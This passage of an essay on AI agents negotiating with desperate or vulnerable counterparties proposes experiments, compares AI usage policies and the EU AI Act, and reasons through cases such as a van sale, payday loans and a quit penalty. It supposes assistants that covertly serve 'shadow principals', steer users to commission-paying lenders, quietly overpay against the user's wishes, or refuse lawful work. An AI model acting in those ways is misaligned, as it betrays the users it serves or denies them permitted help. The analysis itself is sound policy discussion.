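Nobody seems to have published a test of how an AI agent bargains with someone who is elderly, unrepresented or genuinely desperate, or of whether models will draft one-sided terms on request. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) examined how well four small models draft 22 types of contract clause, but not whether they would draft one-sided terms.

AgenticPay included one small test of extreme terms. A scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped in a clause such as a lifetime rent freeze, and sellers that used GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-VL-32B consistently refused. Those agents were protecting their own users, so their refusals don't show whether they would write such a clause against someone else.

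The van sale could be the basis for a direct test. Researchers would ask an assistant to buy the same van from four sellers.

| Seller | Lowest price she would take | What she tells the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| In no hurry | $6,000 | She can wait for a good price |
| Doesn't want the van | $2,500 | She inherited it and wants her driveway back |
| Needs the money | $2,500 | She owes $2,400 in rent by Friday |
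| Needs the money and can prove it | $2,500 | The same, with a photo of the eviction notice |

The second and third sellers would accept the same price, so comparing them separates need from willingness to sell cheaply. An assistant that paid the third seller less than the second would be taking advantage of her need, while one that paid her more would be making some allowance for it. The fourth seller would show whether assistants ignore need or just doubt that it is real. Other versions could make the seller 80 years old, give her her own agent, or change the user's instruction from "get a fair deal" to "get it as cheaply as you can".

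The researchers should also record whether the assistant mentions the deadline, says anything false, tells the user the ordinary price or refuses to help. If prices typically varied by about $1,000, the researchers would need around 175 negotiations with each seller to have a good chance of detecting a $300 difference. This experiment would be small compared with the 11,200 runs by Pan and colleagues.

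It would be better to have people play the sellers, because an AI seller might hold out when a worried person wouldn't. The researchers could pay them according to the price they got and make up any shortfall afterwards.

Researchers could test drafting by asking a model to write a lease that favours the landlord as much as possible. Some prompts would describe the tenant as an elderly woman with no lawyer, and others as a company with its own legal department. The researchers would count the clauses that no local court would enforce and note whether the model warned the landlord about them. Such clauses matter because tenants may obey them anyway, as the Ann Arbor study suggested.

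## What an assistant should do when asked to help

An experiment could show what assistants do when a deal involves a desperate seller, but not what they should do. Developers and lawmakers have already written rules relevant to that question, though they probably weren't thinking of cases like the van sale.

### What existing rules leave open

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from using the company's models for "deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals", including practices based on a person's "specific social or economic situation". The examples are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection. The seller's unpaid rent is surely an economic situation, but the policy doesn't define "abusive". Anyone applying it to the van would first have to decide whether buying it for $2,600 takes unfair advantage of her, which is the original question. The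 policy doesn't ban any industry outright, so a payday lender may use Anthropic's models as long as its lending isn't "predatory", which the policy doesn't define either.

The policy is clearer about tactics. Customers may not try to convince people that they are talking to a human, collect private information without permission, or use techniques to infer someone's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. They also may not support a product that distorts people's behaviour by manipulating them in ways that impair their decisions. A buyer's assistant that searched the seller's private accounts for signs of eviction, or scored her messages for panic, would probably break these rules, but one that read about the rent in her advertisement and offered $2,600 probably wouldn't. These rules apply to customers, so they also leave open what a model should tell a user whose request is lawful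 but unfair.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives models instructions ranked by authority, with fixed rules at the top and defaults that users can change lower down. Its commitments rule out using models for targeted manipulation or to help with severe harms such as forced labour. But none of its rules on harm, honesty and obedience is about lawful one-sided bargains. A model must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and should refuse a request only when a rule requires it. For example, it should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify the business. By analogy, it should help the user buy the van without lecturing them.

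OpenAI is stricter about politics. Under its Model Spec, a model should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The Spec has no similar example about exploiting the neighbour's unpaid rent to get his van cheaply. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, but the listed changes mostly concern teenagers and false premises, not the people users bargain with.

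By default, OpenAI's models should not mislead third parties, but a user can override this with an explicit instruction. Even then, models must refuse to help with illegal conduct, and misleading people with a model's output may break OpenAI's usage policies. Inventing a safety recall would be fraud. Bluffing about the most the user would pay is harder to classify, as it is for human lawyers.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Anthropic's list is nearly identical. But the prohibition applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The van sale probably meets neither condition. The seller would have accepted $2,600 from anyone, so the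 assistant may not have distorted her behaviour. Whether the sale harms her depends on the baseline, and if regulators compare it with no deal, most mutually advantageous exploitation will fall outside the prohibition. The Act also places no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, though it still covers the developer.

These rules cover lies, snooping and illegal contracts fairly well, but they provide much less guidance when an honest assistant offers a desperate person a very low price.

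### Six possible responses

| Response | Cost to the user | Effect on the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Help fully | None | Gains $100 at a price of $2,600 |
| Help, but tell the user the price looks unfair | Perhaps some annoyance | Gains more if the user raises the offer; loses the sale if the user gives up |
| Suggest fairer terms, such as $5,200 | $2,600, but only if the user agrees | Gains another $2,600 if the user agrees |
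| Decline certain tactics or clauses | Perhaps a higher price | Faces less pressure, though the price may still be low |
| Refuse | Time, and perhaps the van | May get a better offer or no offer |
| Alert the seller | Loss of confidentiality, and up to $4,400 | Can bargain harder, but the user may walk away |

An assistant can combine several of these. For example, it might suggest offering $5,200, then make the user's lower offer but refuse to invent a rival seller.

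The assistant could alert the seller by telling her what similar vans sell for, which anyone can look up, or by telling her that the user would pay $7,000, which only the user could have told it. OpenAI instructs models to treat what users tell them as confidential by default, so revealing the user's limit would clearly break OpenAI's rules. Users would also stop telling assistants their real limits, which would make assistants worse at finding deals for anyone.

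### The case for full service

A user expects an assistant to be on their side. *Designing Loyalty* (Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes that lawmakers impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop or run AI agents in high-stakes consumer settings. The company would have to put the user's interests first within the task the user delegated, as a lawyer does for a client. The paper proposes no matching duty to the person on the other side.

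But the disloyalty they describe is a company serving itself, for example when a travel agent books a more expensive affiliated hotel and doesn't mention cheaper ones. An assistant that openly tells the user "similar vans sell for $6,000, and I won't make up another offer" isn't disloyal in that way. One that quietly offered the seller $4,000 out of concern for her would be, because the user would pay more without having agreed to it. Loyalty is a good reason for an assistant to state its objections openly, but a much weaker reason for it not to object at all.

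Another argument is that the bargain belongs to the two people making it. The seller has decided that $2,600 is better than eviction, and an assistant that overrules her treats her as unable to judge for herself. This is a reason not to refuse for her own good, but the assistant can still tell the user that the price is low, since the user is free to ignore the remark. OpenAI asks models to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness. Some users probably haven't noticed how far below the ordinary price their offer is, and would want to know.

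People also disagree about what is fair. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a serious worry because philosophers have at least half a dozen tests of a fair price. But an assistant can report that similar vans sell for $6,000, or object to a lie, without choosing among those tests.

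The assistant may also be missing important facts. OpenAI points out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. The user may have only $2,600, the van may need a new engine, or the seller may have invented the rent. These possibilities are a strong reason not to refuse or warn the seller, because the assistant would be acting on an unchecked guess. They matter less if the assistant only raises its concern with the user, who can correct any mistake.

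The last argument for full service is that objections can drive the buyer away. Suppose, as before, that a sale at $2,600 is worth $3,100 to the seller once the full cost of eviction is counted. If the assistant's remark persuades the user to pay $5,200, she gains another $2,600. If it annoys the user into giving up, she loses the $3,100. On average, the remark helps sellers as long as it drives away no more than eight buyers for every ten it persuades. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens, but few people are likely to give up a $4,400 gain because of one polite sentence. A refusal is riskier, since the user then has to do the work or find other help.

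### The case for holding back

A skilled assistant could leave an ordinary seller badly outmatched. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, ask whose bots will bargain better and warn of an arms race that favours people with more computing power, data and skill. They also point out that money spent on a stronger bargaining position can be entirely wasted. If the buyer and seller each pay $50 for better negotiating software and the price stays the same, together they are $100 worse off.

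Agents have often failed to press an advantage unless researchers trained them to, so this objection applies mostly to assistants that developers have built to win. Giving the seller an equally good assistant would answer part of the objection, but she would still face her deadline.

AI can also make desperation easier to detect. Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to many services can work out that its user is in financial distress, even if the user never mentioned it. A buyer's assistant could work out the same about a seller, whereas a human buyer would usually learn about the rent only if she brought it up.

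Stocker and Lehr think AI agents may replace some market prices with "market of one" deals, in which two parties bargain over a price that applies to them alone. In Locke's example, a merchant could overcharge a captain in danger only because he happened to notice the danger, but an assistant could look for signs of distress in every purchase.

A defender of full service can reply that the same information might help the seller, because an assistant that knows she needs the money by Friday can arrange to pay her by then. This is a good reason to let assistants notice need, but how they use it matters. A seller who mentions her rent is asking for a quick sale, not offering a $3,400 discount.

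The strongest reason for restraint is scale. Suppose the seller has time to call five buyers, and each of them independently has a 20 percent chance of offering a fair price. Her chance of getting at least one fair offer is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67 percent

Suppose all five buyers leave the bargaining to the same assistant, and it has learned to open low whenever a seller sounds desperate. Calling around no longer helps her. Even if nobody voted for it or wrote it down, a model's habit can work like a rule across millions of deals, far more than one ruthless human negotiator could make.

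An assistant's wide use is also a reason to be wary of refusals. If half of all buyers used an assistant that refused to help them buy from anyone in financial trouble, a seller who said she needed rent money would lose half her buyers. That would be close to a partial ban on buying from the people the refusals were meant to protect. It is safer for a widely used assistant to inform users and let them decide what to offer. Their choices will differ, so the seller has some chance of finding a generous buyer.

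### The van

Suppose the user writes, "Get me this van as cheaply as you can", and the assistant finds the rent and the deadline in the seller's advertisement. It should help, because the seller needs a buyer. But before making an offer, it should tell the user that similar vans sell for about $6,000 and that this seller might accept much less only because she faces eviction. It could suggest $5,200 as a fair price for a quick sale, which would still leave the user $1,800 ahead.

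If the user has only $2,600 in cash, the assistant could propose paying that on Friday and another $260 a month for ten months. The seller would get her rent on time and $5,200 in all, though she would bear the risk that the user stops paying. Someone bargaining alone might not think of this, and the assistant can easily suggest it.

If a user who could pay more still insists on $2,600, the assistant should probably make the offer in neutral words, since refusing could leave the seller with nothing. It should not write "nobody else is going to call", look for more evidence of her troubles or give her ten minutes to decide. Someone who agrees with Wood that the real wrong is using her vulnerability will object that even a neutral offer helps the user do that. That may be true, but making a neutral offer is a smaller wrong than pressing her, and she can at least consider it calmly.

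OpenAI would need to change its rules to get this behaviour reliably. A truthful message about the deadline isn't illegal or clearly manipulative, so a model has no obvious grounds for refusing to write one. A default against using the other party's hardship to lower the price would fit the existing system, and OpenAI could decide separately whether users may override it. The default would matter even if they could override it, because most people who ask for a good price don't specify tactics.

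The assistant shouldn't warn the seller on its own initiative. But if she asks whether $2,600 is a normal price, it must not answer yes. It can reply that it represents the buyer and that she should check other listings, which is honest and reveals nothing the user told it in confidence.

### A renewable high-cost loan

A lender asks an assistant for a standard contract for $300 loans with a $45 fee every two weeks and unlimited renewals, in a state that allows such loans. The contract is for every borrower, so nobody has to identify a desperate individual. New borrowers are the most likely to misjudge the cost.

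The assistant could draft the contract and show the total cost after zero, three and five renewals just above the signature line. It could also suggest gradual repayment. If the borrower repaid $50 of the loan every two weeks and the fee stayed at 15 percent of the balance, she would be out of debt in 12 weeks.

| 12 weeks in debt | Total fees | Largest single payment |
|---|---|---|
| Five renewals, then repayment | $270.00 | $345 |
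| $50 of the loan repaid every two weeks | $157.50 | $95 |

The lender would give up $112.50 in fees on that loan, although it might lose less to defaults. It may well decline the suggestion. The assistant should still refuse to hide the renewal fee in small print or to describe the loan as costing "only 15 percent" when comparing it with a credit card's yearly rate. If the lender explains that its profits depend on new customers not understanding renewals, the assistant should refuse the whole job. Anthropic's policy leaves users to define "predatory," but this lending would meet almost any definition.

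Refusing to help with every such contract would do little for borrowers, since the lender can copy a competitor's form, but improving the contract could help thousands of people who sign it. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review an AI recommendation about an individual's loan, and requires its customer to tell the borrower that AI was used. But it exempts business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific person, so a standard form would probably not get that review, even though it affects every borrower.

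### A factory contract with a penalty for quitting

A factory owner asks an assistant for help with a contract that pays workers $10 a week and charges them $40 (four weeks' pay) if they leave within a year. The workers could earn $8 a week elsewhere. The wage may be unfair, but the assistant should worry more about the penalty.

A worker gains $2 a week from the job, so paying the $40 penalty would wipe out her gain from 20 weeks of work. Suppose the work turns out to be so exhausting that the job is worth only $7 a week to her. Leaving would make her only $1 a week better off, so she would need 40 weeks to recover the penalty. If fewer than 40 weeks of the year remained, she would do better to stay in a job she no longer wants.

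The usual defence of sweatshop jobs depends on workers being free to reject them, and many of the Ethiopian workers quit after finding out what the job was like. A penalty for quitting makes people commit to a job before they know what it is like. If the penalty is so large that they can't leave, the arrangement starts to look like forced labour, which OpenAI says its models must never facilitate.

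So the assistant should write the rest of the contract but decline this clause, even where it is lawful. OpenAI tells models to take a similar approach when someone wants prohibited help with a permissible goal. Here the goal is to keep workers, and the owner could instead pay a $20 bonus to anyone who stays six months. That would cost the owner money but leave workers free to go. An owner who spends $40 training each worker has a better case for recovering some of it, with the amount falling each month, but that case doesn't apply to jobs that need almost no training.

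One objection is that the owner might not hire without the penalty clause, and some workers would then lose a job they would have accepted. The assistant should take that possibility seriously. But the owner can still hire under the other terms or add the clause by hand, so declining to write one clause puts those jobs at much less risk than refusing to help with the contract at all.

### Paying a kidney donor

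Buying a kidney is illegal in nearly every country, and where it is, an assistant should refuse to arrange the purchase. It could still help a patient reimburse a donor's travel costs or lost wages where the law allows that. The harder case is a patient in Iran who has found a matching seller through the official system and wants help negotiating the payment above the legal minimum.

The patient is the user but isn't obviously the stronger side. The seller may be in debt, but the patient is seriously ill and may also be poor. If the assistant refuses, the patient could miss out on a transplant, which is far worse than losing a van. The assistant should therefore be reluctant to refuse to help with a lawful payment just because the price is low, especially if the patient can't pay more.

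The assistant can do more good by improving the other terms. The sellers in Chennai got less than they expected, so the assistant could suggest that the patient deposit the full payment with a third party before the operation. It could also suggest that the patient pay for the seller's medical care after the government's year of cover ends. If the patient can afford only $4,400, setting aside $400 of it for later check-ups might protect the seller's health, but the seller should decide, since the $400 would come out of their payment.

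The assistant shouldn't use the seller's debts to push the price down. It also shouldn't help the patient recruit someone who hasn't already decided to sell, because Rippon's worry about pressure applies strongly to messages aimed at people in debt. It should urge the patient to make sure the seller gets independent counselling from someone who can explain how earlier sellers fared. If the messages suggest that a husband is forcing his wife to sell, there is no valid consent to protect, and the assistant should stop helping with the sale.

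### When the desperate seller is the user

Suppose the van's seller asks the assistant for help, so she is the user and the buyer is the counterparty. The assistant should do what a human representative would, starting by advertising the van at around $6,000 and keeping her deadline out of the messages. Stocker and Lehr think agents may help consumers by finding better offers and making it easier to switch platforms. Finding a second buyer would help her more than clever wording, because it would reduce the first buyer's power over her.

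If $2,600 is still the only offer on Friday, the assistant should tell the seller that it is far below the ordinary price and then help her accept it. Refusing because the deal is unfair would make no sense, since she is the person the unfairness hurts. It is consistent for an assistant to object when a buyer proposes $2,600 and to help a seller who has decided to take it.

A woman desperate to sell her van might ask the assistant to invent another buyer. Her lie would be easier to forgive than a similar lie from someone trying to get the van cheaply, but the assistant still shouldn't tell it. It usually can't check who is desperate, and if need excused lying, any user could claim to be in need. If the buyer asks whether she has to sell this week, the assistant can decline to answer.

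Her poverty doesn't entitle her to exploit anyone either. Suppose a buyer will lose a delivery job unless they have a van by tomorrow, and she wants to charge them $6,900. The assistant should tell her, as it would tell any other user, that this is $900 above the ordinary price and that the buyer would pay it only because of an emergency. She may have a stronger reason to want the money, but it is no fairer for her to profit from the buyer's emergency than for someone else to profit from hers.

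She also has more to fear from a disloyal assistant than the buyer did. Stocker and Lehr describe "shadow principals", such as developers and advertisers, whose interests an agent may serve without the user knowing. An assistant that knows she can't pay her rent could steer her towards a payday lender that pays it a commission. Smith and colleagues would require companies to disclose such commissions, and to get informed consent before using what they learn from an agent's work for anything except the user's task. They admit that disclosure works only if people have alternatives and the time and skill to assess what is disclosed, and by Friday she may have none of these. They would also ban steering users towards a company's partners when this materially undermines the users' interests, which would protect her better than disclosure.

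The buyer may well use an assistant from the same company as hers. Her assistant has information about the rent that would be very useful to the buyer's. The confidentiality rule that stopped the buyer's assistant from revealing the $7,000 limit also stops her assistant from revealing her deadline.
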